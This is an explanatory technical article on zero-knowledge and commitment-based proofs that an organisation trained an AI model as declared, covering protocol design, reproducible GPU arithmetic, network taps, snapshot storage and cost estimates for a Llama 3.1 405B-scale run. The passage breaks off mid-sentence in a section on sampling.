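# Genesis, in-training and ex-ante proofs of how a model was trained, and what each costs an auditor

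## What a proof of training is, and the three points at which it can be made

A proof of training is evidence that an organisation trained an AI model on the dataset, by the procedure and within the limit on computation that it declared. The *trainer* is the organisation that trains the model and must provide the proof. The *auditor* is the outside party that demands and checks it, such as a national regulator or an inspectorate set up under a treaty. Interest in such proofs comes largely from regulation. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk at about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) during training. An American executive order, revoked in 2025, used 10²⁶. Both rules depend on the trainer's own report of the figure, as Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification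 for frontier AI training is possible*, and there is not yet a technical way to check that report.

The overview *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of training from two related kinds of proof. A proof of inference shows that a particular finished model produced a particular output from a given input. An audit proof certifies a single property of the training, for instance that the trainer added the privacy noise it had declared, without checking the rest of the computation. A proof of training in the strict sense covers the update steps themselves. It can show that the trainer followed the declared procedure, but the resulting model may still be bad or dangerous.

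### One training step

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Training adjusts them in steps. At each step the trainer takes a batch, which is a small portion of the dataset, and runs it through the network to get predictions (the forward pass). A number called the loss measures how far the predictions fall from the right answers. The trainer then works back through the network to find the gradient, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the backward pass). Last comes the weight update, for which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, give the basic rule:

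new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. Large runs use more elaborate update rules, but the sequence of batch, forward pass, backward pass and update stays the same.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and predicts *w* times its input. If *w* is 2 and the batch holds one example with input 3 and right answer 9, the forward pass gives 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 2 to 2.9.

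An auditor who is given only the weight 2.9 can't tell whether it came from the example (3, 9). An example with input 1 and right answer 11 would also produce it, because the prediction would be 2 and the gradient would again be (2 − 11) × 1 = −9. The trainer could also have started at 2.9 and trained on nothing.

Two different training histories will not produce the same billions of weights by accident, but a dishonest trainer can construct a false history that ends in the right ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes several ways to do this. The trainer can declare "random" starting weights that are already close to the final ones. It can manufacture training examples whose gradient pushes the weights in a chosen direction, or get a similar effect by putting genuine examples in a carefully chosen order. An auditor therefore can't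 determine from the final weights alone how a model was trained, and a history that the trainer supplies afterwards may be forged.

The brute-force way to check a training claim is to rerun the whole training and compare the results. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. It would also need the trainer's data and weights, which are trade secrets. A usable proof therefore has to let the auditor check only a small part of the run, preferably without seeing even that part.

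### Fixing data without showing it

The basic tool is the commitment, a short published fingerprint that fixes some data without revealing it. Commitments rest on hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short output so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A Merkle root is a useful commitment for a large array because the trainer can later reveal one entry and prove that it matches the commitment without revealing the others.

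A small example uses the numbers 7, 2, 8 and 5 and a toy hash that turns two numbers *a* and *b* into the last two digits of *a*² + 3*b*. The first pair, 7 and 2, gives 49 + 6 = 55. The second pair, 8 and 5, gives 64 + 15 = 79. Hashing 55 and 79 together gives 3,025 + 237 = 3,262, whose last two digits are 62. The trainer publishes only this final number, which is called the Merkle root.

Later, the auditor asks for the third entry. The trainer answers "8" and supplies the two other numbers needed to compute the root: the neighbour, 5, and the hash of the other pair, 55. The auditor hashes 8 with 5 to get 79, then 55 with 79 to get 62, which matches the root, and accepts the answer. If the trainer had answered "6" with the same two numbers, the auditor would have reached 78 and rejected it.

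The toy hash would not be secure in practice. A trainer who also lies about the neighbour, and says it is 81, gets from 6 to 79 and so to the correct root. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute. The path from entry to root stays short even for very large arrays, with two levels for four entries and about thirty for a billion.

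Opening an entry in this way still shows the auditor the entry and its neighbour. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the auditor that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. The trainer in the example could prove that the third entry under root 62 is even without revealing that it is 8. Cryptographers define "revealing nothing" precisely with a simulator, a procedure that produces a transcript of the proof without knowing the secret. If the auditor cannot tell this transcript from the real one, the real one cannot have given the secret away.

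Together, the two tools make it possible to prove a training step. For the one-weight model, the proof would show that there is an old weight, an input and a right answer, each committed under its published root, and that applying the update rule to them gives the new weight committed under the next root. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a proof of training in general as one that shows a model "is trained correctly on a committed dataset" and reveals nothing else about the model or the data.

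In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the auditor reads the published roots, the fingerprints of network traffic, the proof itself, and a hash of the *training specification*, which is the trainer's private, machine-readable description of one complete training step. Weights, gradients and the specification stay with the trainer. The auditor can still infer the number of layers and the rough scale of the model, but Peigné and colleagues argue that trainers already disclose both under the regulations in question.

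### Commit first, learn the questions afterwards

A commitment stops the trainer from changing its answer, but the trainer can still commit to invented numbers. A trainer that does so risks getting caught if the auditor checks a place it could not foresee, so the trainer must commit before learning where the check will be.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the auditor plans to examine 1,000 of them. A trainer who learns the list beforehand can carry out those 1,000 as declared and do anything it likes in the other 99,000. A trainer who learns the auditor's questions before publishing its record can compute a record to fit them. In either case, every check passes and the auditor learns almost nothing.

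Peigné and colleagues therefore prescribe a fixed order:

1. Before training, the auditor draws a random seed, publishes a commitment to it and keeps the seed itself secret.
2. During the run, the trainer publishes its commitments step by step, each linked to the one before. This chain is the *public record*.
3. The auditor signs the last link, which freezes the record.
4. Only now does the auditor reveal the seed, from which a fixed rule derives the steps, layers and entries to examine.

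The first item also binds the auditor, who cannot switch to a more convenient seed after seeing the finished record. If the trainer cannot open an entry that the seed selects, the auditor rejects the run rather than drawing another entry. To get answers during the run, auditors can apply the same order to one segment at a time, freezing each segment before they reveal its seed.

This principle does not depend on zero-knowledge proofs. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also proposes sampling at random from records committed in advance, but its tentative first choice is to examine the samples on computers cut off from any network. Its plan B is to use zero-knowledge proofs, "if and when they mature".

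### Earlier proposals

The idea of checking a training run by its intermediate states goes back to Jia and colleagues. In their scheme, the trainer keeps a log of batches and intermediate weights so that a verifier can recompute selected stretches. They designed it for ownership disputes and untrusted workers rather than for regulators. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to governments and treaties. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the trainer would have to account for each fingerprint with a matching training history. Shavit presented this as a high-level design and identified its open problems. In the same year, Choi and colleagues studied how to verify which data had produced a given set of weights. They blocked several known forgeries by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from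 a hash of the dataset, so that changing a single bit of the data would scramble the order. Their tests took little compute, but they acknowledged that the tests were heuristic, and the auditor had to see the data and the weights. Cryptographic proof would in principle have solved both problems, but they judged it too slow to be practical.

### The three proofs

In a proposal posted on 3 June 2026, Peigné and colleagues try to show that cryptographic proof can be practical at the largest scale. The proposal covers pre-training, the first and longest stage of making a language model, and applies to dense models, which use every weight to process every piece of text. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Its cost estimates are for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's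 model with 405 billion weights. An auditor can ask for proof at three points.

| Proof | When | What it shows | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis proof | Once, after the trainer has committed to its data, starting weights and specification, and before the public record begins | One complete step from the committed starting weights followed the training specification | The auditor picks the data at random; the trainer runs the step and proves it |
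| In-training step proof | Many times, during the run or after it | A sampled part of a later step agrees with the public record and, for values that crossed the network, with the network anchor | The auditor picks the step and the entries; the trainer recomputes them and proves the result |
| Ex-ante attestation | The trainer fixes a limit before the run; the check accompanies the step proofs | The running total has stayed within the limit so far | The trainer publishes the limit and carries a counter forward; the auditor checks each proof |

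The *network anchor* is a device that independently fingerprints the traffic between machines in the training cluster. The proposal needs it because the trainer produces all the other commitments, and a determined trainer could fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place.

The three proofs in the table overlap, so an auditor may need more than one. All three draw on the same commitments, and the ex-ante attestation has no separate proof because the in-training step proofs contain its counter. An auditor who wants a cap on computation enforced must therefore ask for step proofs as well.

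In "ex-ante attestation", the trainer makes a claim before the run (*ex ante* means "beforehand") and proves it during the run. The proof cannot come earlier, because before the first step there are no gradients or updated weights, and so no computation to prove anything about. Suppose the trainer commits to a cap of 10²⁵ operations. At that point the auditor has only a promise, though one the trainer cannot quietly rewrite later. During the run, each step's proof shows that the count up to that step is still under the cap. The trainer can still let the chips compute past the cap, but unless it breaks the cryptography, it cannot produce an acceptable proof for the step that crosses it.

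The genesis proof comes at the start of training, but it too follows the step it covers. The trainer runs the first step on the auditor's data and then proves what it ran. The proof does not cover step 2 or any later step.

The full protocol is a design, and Peigné and colleagues report no complete prototype. They have measured some components, chiefly the slowdown from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, which was between 1.6 and 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight processors. The proving times and prices are estimates based on an assumed proving speed that they say may be optimistic. They know of no zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that the chips use. They would count a demonstration on a model with a million weights as success, but warn that a fundamental obstacle at that stage would mean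 redesigning the protocol. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, with thirteen open problems to work through.

Work since June has not closed that gap. Training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an October system, estimates proving times for models of 0.125 to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations on synthetic numbers in fixed-point format (a simpler arithmetic than floating point) and adding up the results to match each model's size. One of the proposal's three authors has meanwhile raised money for follow-up theory, leaving prototypes to an implementation team. The funding page, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026),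 says that if the project fails, the most likely reason is that none of its protocols is both affordable and secure against attack.

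## Preparing a run so that it can be proved

A trainer has to prepare in advance to prove what it did, because all three proofs depend on records it keeps during the run and on arithmetic that gives the same result when the trainer repeats it. In the budget that Peigné and colleagues draw up, these preparations cost far more than the proofs themselves.

### Which runs qualify

The design covers the pre-training of a dense model on a single site. Peigné and colleagues started there because it is the simplest case, every later stage of training builds on a pre-trained model, and they think pre-training accounts for the largest share of training computation. They say the missing cases can be added without a new design, but so far they have only listed the requirements for each addition.

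In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few specialised sub-networks, the experts. The router's choices depend on the data, so the trainer can't list a step's operations in advance. The trainer would have to publish a fingerprint of the routing decisions at every step and prove that the router picked the experts with the highest scores. Extending the method to these models would also require a fixed rule for breaking ties and a way to interpret network traffic whose layout changes with the routing.

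Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty, because the model trains on text it has just generated. The trainer can't commit to that text in advance, but can commit to the random seeds, so that the same model always generates the same text. The trainer must also commit to the reward. If a fixed rule sets the reward, such as whether a program passes its tests, the trainer can write that rule into the specification. If another trained model sets it, that model needs its own commitment. Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code.

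When a run spans several data centres, different parties may control different stretches of the network. The auditor would then have to reconcile fingerprints from several network anchors whose clocks disagree, and allow for the possibility that a site reports false fingerprints. A device on the outside network also can't monitor traffic inside each machine, where GPUs, the processors that do nearly all the arithmetic of training, exchange data over short direct connections (NVLink, in Nvidia's machines). A protected area on the GPU might one day fingerprint this traffic, but Nvidia's present version, Confidential Compute, lacks the interface and the speed to do this.

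The design is also limited to checking arithmetic in BF16 and FP32, which use 16 and 32 bits per number. Peigné and colleagues note that the industry is moving towards 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but leave the cost of verifying those for later study.

They don't estimate what share of frontier training this leaves out, but their examples suggest that it is large. Of the three big models they name, only Llama 3.1 405B is dense. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, are mixtures of experts. They acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are "increasingly load-bearing for frontier capability", and that frontier runs increasingly use more than one data centre. An auditor could get no proofs for a mixture-of-experts model, and could get them only up to the end of pre-training for a dense model that later goes through reinforcement learning.

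### The opening commitment

Before training, the trainer publishes a single hash that fixes three things:

commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of the starting weights )

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means concatenation. The dataset and the weights enter as Merkle roots, so the trainer can later open a single batch or layer. The specification enters as a plain hash.

Most of the work goes into writing the specification, which lists every operation in every layer, forward and backward, with its dimensions. It also fixes the update rule, the seed that shuffles the data, the division of work among the GPUs, and the tensors (arrays of numbers) that the trainer will fingerprint. It even specifies the type of chip, the rounding rule, the version of the attention software and the order in which the chip adds up a sum. The program that checks the proofs rejects any operation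 not listed there. The proofs don't certify any source of randomness that the trainer leaves out of the specification.

Trainers write their programs in PyTorch or JAX, so somebody has to build a converter to this format, which is one of the thirteen open problems. Errors in the converter would make honest trainers' proofs fail, but they would not help a dishonest trainer, because the auditor accepts only proofs that match the committed specification.

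Peigné and colleagues don't estimate the cost of this stage. Hashing the training data should be quick. They cite about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which implies 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 62 terabytes at four bytes each. At 100 GB a second, the middle of the range they assume for hashing on one H100 (the Nvidia GPU used for that model), this would take about ten minutes. The larger burdens are the engineering time and the lost freedom. A trainer that wants to change its data mixture during a run would have to plan the change before the first step.

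### Making the arithmetic repeatable

When the auditor asks about a step, the trainer runs it again from stored weights and proves that the results agree with the roots it published during the original run. The second run must produce exactly the same bits, because a difference in the last bit of one number gives a completely different root and would make an honest trainer appear to have cheated.

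Repeating an ordinary training run doesn't give exactly the same result, because a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and may combine their partial results in whatever order they finish, which can change from one run to the next.

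The remedy is to fix the order. For each kind of operation, Peigné and colleagues chose software that always adds in the same sequence. They then measured the slowdown by training Llama 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on eight H100s:

| Tokens per sequence | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
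| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Matrix multiplication accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of this, and communication between the GPUs adds almost nothing. The rest comes from attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others. Its backward pass takes 23 to 82 per cent longer in repeatable mode, and the slowdown grows with sequence length.

The cost estimate for Llama 3.1 405B uses these percentages unchanged, although that model is 58 times as large as the 7B model and trained on 16,384 GPUs. The true figure could be lower, because attention takes up a smaller share of the work as layers get wider, and the 405B model's layers are four times as wide. But longer sequences would raise the figure, and it can't be determined by extrapolating from eight GPUs.

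Faster attention software would help most. Peigné and colleagues cite DASH, a 2026 scheduling method that runs the repeatable backward pass 1.28 times as fast as the standard repeatable mode. The same speedup in the worst case would cut the penalty from 82 per cent to about 42 per cent. They aim for a penalty under 5 per cent on sequences of 8,000 tokens or more.

The operator can also record the order of the additions and repeat it later. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator logs the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work and the size of each batch. A different machine can then reproduce the original arithmetic, including its rounding errors. The paper's author has demonstrated this for inference with a small model, Qwen3 4B. The operator must still avoid sums whose order depends on which thread finishes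 first. The ordinary backward pass of attention contains such sums, so record-keeping alone would not remove the main overhead in training.

Some researchers aim for identical results on different hardware. Verde, a 2025 system that the same draft describes, achieves this for inference across several Nvidia GPUs by controlling the order of operations and computing in FP32. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* applies the idea to training. An auditor who doubts a result repeats the training on its own GPUs, and a binary search through the stored weights finds the step where the two runs diverge. Peigné and colleagues don't need identical results across hardware, because the trainer can rerun the step on the same kind of chip. But they need a proof circuit that reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly, and engineers would currently have to build one by hand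 for each type of chip, such as Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X or Intel's Gaudi3.

The measurements in the table cover only fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores a slice of the model's weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. Frontier runs usually add tensor parallelism, in which the GPUs of one machine split a single matrix multiplication and then add up their partial results. They do this at every layer, and the fast standard routine for the sum is not repeatable for messages above 128 MB. Peigné and colleagues found two repeatable settings. One loses 64 per cent of the bandwidth, and the other loses 89 per cent, which they call unusable.

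They give two answers on how this would affect a whole run. In one place they say the better setting could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time of each step. In another they expect little effect, because a GPU can compute while it communicates, and they give the example of a 100 MB message that takes 0.6 milliseconds. But a message of that size is below the 128 MB limit, so the standard routine would handle it anyway. With the dimensions they use for Llama 3.1 405B, a portion of 2,048 tokens produces a 67 MB message and a portion of 8,192 tokens produces a 268 MB one. Whether a run has this problem therefore depends on how many tokens each group of GPUs processes at a time.

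They propose a purpose-built routine for eight GPUs that always adds in the same order. They think it could match the speed of the standard routine because the group of GPUs and the size of the messages never change during a run. Other forms of communication look easier. In their tests, sums between two machines came out the same at every size from 32 to 1,024 MB with default settings. Fixing the order doesn't correct for chips that occasionally miscalculate, so an audit has to allow for those errors separately.

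### Fingerprinting the run

At each step, the trainer computes Merkle roots for six tensors in every layer: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values used to compute attention, and the attention output. A second process on the GPU hashes them while training continues. Only the roots go into the public record. With one 32-byte root per tensor, the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B add about 24 kilobytes per step.

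The data hashed to produce the roots is much larger. Four of the six tensors take up 67 MB each, and the keys and values take up 4 MB each, which makes about 275 MB per layer and 35 GB for the whole model. That figure, from the proposal, covers only 2,048 tokens. At about 17 MB per token, the GPUs would have to hash 17 terabytes at every step for a batch of a million tokens. The percentage slowdown need not rise, because the training computation also grows with the number of tokens, and the same GPUs share the training and the hashing.

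Peigné and colleagues expect that slowdown to be 0.5 to 1.5 per cent with an optimised routine. For a simpler routine they give 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, of which reading the data from memory would account for only 0.2 percentage points. They list the hashing overhead among the numbers that still need testing under realistic conditions.

The choice of hash function is another reason to run that test early. The design uses Poseidon for these roots because checking it inside a proof takes about a hundredth of the computation that SHA-256 does, but Poseidon is slow on ordinary hardware. Peigné and colleagues put it below 1 GB a second on commercial network processors and FPGAs (chips that can be rewired for one task), while their estimate for the H100 assumes 80 to 120 GB a second. A GPU is far better at this kind of arithmetic, but a hundredfold gap is a lot to assume without testing. The low speed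 on network processors also weakens their suggestion that the trainer could move the hashing from the GPU to one of them.

### A witness on the network

Peigné and colleagues describe two forms of the network anchor, the one record of the run that the trainer doesn't produce. In the stronger form, the auditor installs its own device on the cables between the machines. The device copies the passing traffic without disturbing it and builds a Merkle tree of SHA-256 hashes over the contents. Trust depends on physical control of the device. The weaker form uses a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processor, which the cluster may already contain. The card signs its fingerprints of the traffic with a built-in key, so the auditor has to trust the card's maker and its software. They propose this form as a stopgap for early adopters, since it would not be secure against an opponent who could tamper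 with the firmware or the supply chain.

Speed is a problem for both forms. A modern link carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. Nvidia's BlueField-3 card hashes about 10 gigabytes a second in software, a fifth of one such link, and lacks the dedicated SHA-256 hardware that its predecessor had. Peigné and colleagues expect the next version to reach about 40 gigabytes a second. They set a target of more than 100 for the auditor's own device, but still list an open, formally verified design that runs at line speed as an open problem.

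Working out what the bytes on the cable mean is harder. The trainer's roots cover tensors, but the anchor hashes data from packets. NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, splits up tensors to send them, and the layout depends on the library's settings. When GPUs pass a sum around in a ring, the cable carries partial sums that don't correspond to a slice of any tensor. The packets also contain counters and checksums that the anchor has to remove before hashing. Until the parties agree on how to map packets to tensors, the auditor can't tell whether the anchor's fingerprint and the trainer's root refer to the same numbers.

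Peigné and colleagues see three ways to give the anchor messages in a standard format: a modified NCCL with a fixed and documented format, a small audited library that gives the anchor a standardised copy of each message, or a special mode supported by Nvidia. All three would give the same assurance, and they differ mainly in who maintains them. The 36-month timetable depends on solving this problem, along with fast repeatable attention and a working proof of the backward pass. Encouragingly, *A system overview* mentions unpublished work on a custom network stack that sends identical packets on every run, whereas ordinary software for internet traffic divides the data differently each time.

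The proposal counts the anchor's cost to the trainer as roughly zero because separate hardware does the hashing, but it gives no price for that hardware. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the optical links between GPUs would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the price of the data centre, depending on how deep in the network they sit. The estimate uses a unit of 256 GPUs priced at $12 million. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs has 64 such units, so its taps would cost between $1.5 million and $11.5 million, paid once per cluster rather than once per run.

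That price covers less than the proposal needs. Cankaya considers it infeasible to store all of this traffic, and so would examine only a random sample of about 0.01 per cent. The proposal's anchor has to fingerprint every message, because the auditor chooses what to examine only afterwards. Storing hashes instead of the traffic removes most of the storage problem, but every message still has to be processed. Cankaya budgets $5,000 for a chip that can hash one 400-gigabit link. Chips for the 256 links of a unit would cost $1.28 million, or about 11 per cent of the unit's price, and optical parts would add to this. The hashing uses less than a quarter of such a chip, so engineers could probably reduce the cost by having each chip serve several links.

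Even a complete set of taps would miss some traffic. Cankaya's optical taps don't work on copper cables, which manufacturers use inside racks, and the groups of GPUs connected by copper are growing. Google's TPU pods, which can hold more than 9,000 of its AI chips, are an extreme case. A frontier training run could take place entirely within one pod, and taps on the links between pods would record none of it.

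### Snapshots

To rerun a training step, the trainer needs the model's state from just before that step. Peigné and colleagues have the trainer save a snapshot of the weights at every step and keep the most recent ones. They estimate that storing a hundred snapshots of Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 GB each (81 TB in total), would cost about $50,000 a year. The trainer must keep each snapshot for as long as the auditor may ask about it.

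The 810 GB is exactly two bytes for each of the 405 billion weights, so it leaves no room for anything else. This is enough to repeat the forward pass and find the gradient, but not to repeat the weight update. Large runs commonly use Adam, an update rule that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Trainers usually store both in FP32, together with a more precise master copy of the weights. In bytes per weight, the full state is then:

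2 (BF16 weights) + 4 (master copy) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 14

At fourteen bytes per weight, a snapshot of 405 billion weights takes 5.67 terabytes and a hundred snapshots take 567 terabytes, seven times the published figure. A trainer could store twelve bytes per weight instead by recomputing the BF16 weights from the master copy. The proposal's public record does include a commitment to the optimiser's state, and Peigné and colleagues list that state among the things a trainer needs for a replay. They seem to have left it out only from the storage estimate.

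With the correction, storage would cost about $350,000 a year at the same price per terabyte, which is still small compared with a $100 million run. Writing the data fast enough may be harder. The proposal's estimate of hashing overhead assumes that a typical step takes one second. At that pace, the storage system would have to write 810 GB every second for the weights alone, or 5.7 terabytes for the full state. The trainer could save the full state less often and replay the steps in between, but this would require more computation whenever the auditor asks a question.

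### What the trainer pays before any proof

For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné and colleagues arrive at the following overhead:

| Preparation | Cost to the trainer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7B model with eight GPUs, then applied to 405B |
| Fingerprinting | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimated for an optimised routine |
| Snapshots | About $50,000 a year | Estimated for the weights alone |
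| Network anchor | About zero | Assumes separate hardware, which they don't price |
| Total | About $2–10 million | Fully sharded data parallelism only |

The total is 2 to 10 per cent of the training budget, and nearly all of it is GPU time the trainer loses because the run is slower. If tensor parallelism (the last row) added the 6 to 10 per cent that Peigné and colleagues mention as a possibility, the total would rise to roughly $8 million to $20 million until somebody builds the faster routine.

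The trainer has to pay this cost whichever proofs the auditor later requests. It can't fingerprint a step after the tensors are gone, and it doesn't know during the run which steps the auditor will choose, so it has to fingerprint all of them. If the two sides agreed before the run that a genesis proof is enough, the trainer could stop fingerprinting after the first step. But the auditor could not later request proofs of other steps, because there would be no record of them to check.

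## How one training step is checked, and what the check costs

All three proofs use the same procedure to check a training step. The trainer reruns the step, then a separate program checks a random sample of the results inside a proof. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a full-step proof, which covers every layer of the model forward and backward, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. That price is for a step of 2,048 tokens, whereas the steps of the real run contained millions.

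### How the work is divided

The trainer makes the proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly without showing the program's private inputs. Training a model inside a zkVM would be far too slow, because the machine needs about 1,000 cycles to imitate a single floating-point multiplication and addition. Peigné and colleagues therefore keep the training computation outside it:

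1. The trainer loads the stored weights from just before the chosen step and reruns the step on ordinary GPUs.
2. It passes the intermediate results to the zkVM as *hints*, which count as unproven claims.
3. A public program called the proof checker runs inside the zkVM. It reads the private training specification, confirms that it matches the published hash, and works through the operations listed there.
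4. For each sampled entry, the checker confirms that the hinted numbers match the Merkle roots in the public record. It then recomputes the entry from its inputs and compares the results.
5. The auditor checks the finished proof and confirms that it refers to the roots in the public record.

The checker compares the trainer's numbers with the Merkle roots because the trainer could otherwise supply any numbers that are consistent with each other. It also redoes the computation because the trainer could have committed to wrong results.

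The rerun adds nothing to the work of proving, which depends only on the number of constraints. A constraint is one simple equation, such as *a* × *b* = *c*, between numbers inside the proof. These are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime (about two billion in this design), so their arithmetic is exact. Floating-point arithmetic rounds, and Peigné and colleagues propose checking it with eight *precompiles*, which are ready-made sets of constraints for particular operations.

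The most important precompile checks a multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and digits, as in scientific notation. It then uses whole-number arithmetic to check that the digits were multiplied correctly, the exponents were added correctly and the rounding follows the standard. Peigné and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints. Activation functions, the non-linear functions between matrix multiplications, need about 15, because a BF16 number has 65,536 possible values and a table can list the right answer for each. Exponentials, logarithms, roots and divisions take 200 to 250, and a Merkle path takes about 1,500.

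The auditor has to trust the public program, the precompiles and the cryptography of the zkVM. A single missing constraint could allow a false result to pass verification. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives an example from zkLLM, an earlier prover for inference. zkLLM's refactored public code does not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a proof still passes after somebody changes the weights.

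### One entry of a two-layer network

Peigné and colleagues illustrate the check with a two-layer neural network split across two machines. Machine 1 multiplies its input by a weight matrix, replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU activation function) and sends the result to machine 2, which does the same multiplication and replacement with its own matrix. The network anchor fingerprints the message between them.

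The original example has no numbers, so suppose the auditor has picked an output entry on machine 1 with the input row (2, 1, −1) and the weight column (0.5, 3, 1). The checker does the following:

1. It checks the row against the root of the layer's input.
2. It checks the column against the root of the weights.
3. It computes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 3, one multiply-add at a time, and confirms that the root of the layer's output contains a 3 at this position.
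4. It looks up the ReLU of 3, which is 3, and checks it against the root of the activations.
5. It checks the relevant piece of the network message against the anchor's root and confirms that it contains a 3 in the right place.

Suppose the trainer secretly used 1 instead of 0.5 as the first weight and committed to the resulting output, 4. The checker computes 3 from the declared weight, so the comparison fails. If the trainer instead hints a weight of 1 so that the checker also computes 4, the weight no longer matches its root. A trainer that fabricates all its roots can pass the first four checks, but it fails the last one because the anchor's root did not come from the trainer.

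The backward pass works the same way. Machine 2 sends back a gradient for each value it received, say 0.2 for this one. ReLU passes it on unchanged because 3 is positive. The gradient of the first weight is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves that weight from 0.5 to 0.46. This batch has one example. In a larger batch, each weight's gradient is a sum over all the examples, which affects the resources needed for the check.

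The protocol still has a gap. The six roots per layer that Peigné and colleagues include in their overhead estimate cover no gradients, although their example publishes some. The trainer could create the missing roots when it reruns the step, as it already does in their design for two large tensors in each layer. But the auditor has revealed the seed by then. In the formal version of the protocol, the seed determines every sampled entry, so the trainer would know which entries will be checked before it commits to them. The auditor should therefore draw the entries for roots created during the rerun only after the trainer has published those roots.

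### Why the usual shortcut fails

Checking every entry of a matrix product takes a lot of computation. Multiplying an *m* × *d* matrix by a *d* × *n* matrix takes *m* × *d* × *n* multiply-adds. In each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the matrix that produces the attention queries has 16,384 rows and columns. Applying it to 2,048 tokens takes 5.5 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds, which translate to about 5 × 10¹³ constraints.

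For exact arithmetic, Freivalds' algorithm requires much less computation. To check that *AB* = *C*, the checker draws a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which only requires multiplying matrices by vectors. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two results almost always differ. For the query matrix, this takes about 3.4 × 10⁸ multiplications. At one constraint per multiplication, the test would need a twentieth as many constraints as the sampling described below, and it would cover all 33.5 million entries of the product.

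Rounding makes the test reject correct results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and multiplies the row *A* = (1, 1) by a matrix *B* with rows (100, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). The first entry of the product is 100.4, which rounds to 100, so *C* = (100, 0.4). With *r* = (1, 1), *Br* is (100, 0.8), and *A*(*Br*) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. But *Cr* is 100.4, which rounds to 100. The two sides differ although the computer multiplied correctly. Running the test without rounding doesn't help, because *C* already contains a rounding error, and the two sides would still be 100.8 and 100.4.

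If the checker tolerated small differences, a trainer could hide small deviations among them. Peigné and colleagues think a 2025 protocol by Bitan and colleagues, which allows for bounded errors, could be a starting point for solving this. They estimate that a working version for floating-point matrices would cut the main proving overhead by a factor of 10 to 100. Converting the numbers to very long integers would make the test exact, but each operation would take about 121 times as much computation and the rounding would still need a separate check. Training in 8-bit integers would avoid the problem, but Peigné and colleagues say no frontier model has been pre-trained entirely that way.

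### How many entries to sample

Without a shortcut, the checker recomputes randomly chosen entries. If a fraction *f* of the entries is wrong and the auditor draws *k* of them, then

miss probability = (1 − *f*)ᵏ

When 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, 100 samples miss them all 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 samples miss them about once in 23,000 audits. Peigné and colleagues aim for a miss probability of 10⁻²⁰. For small *f*, the number of samples needed is about ln(10²⁰) / *f*, which is 46.05 / 0.01 = 4,605. (The exact formula gives 4,583, so their number is slightly on the safe side.)

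The size of the matrix doesn't appear in the formula, which is why sampling stays affordable for very large models. But it only reliably catches widespread deviations. For the 33.5 million entries that the query matrix produces from 2,048 tokens, the formula gives:

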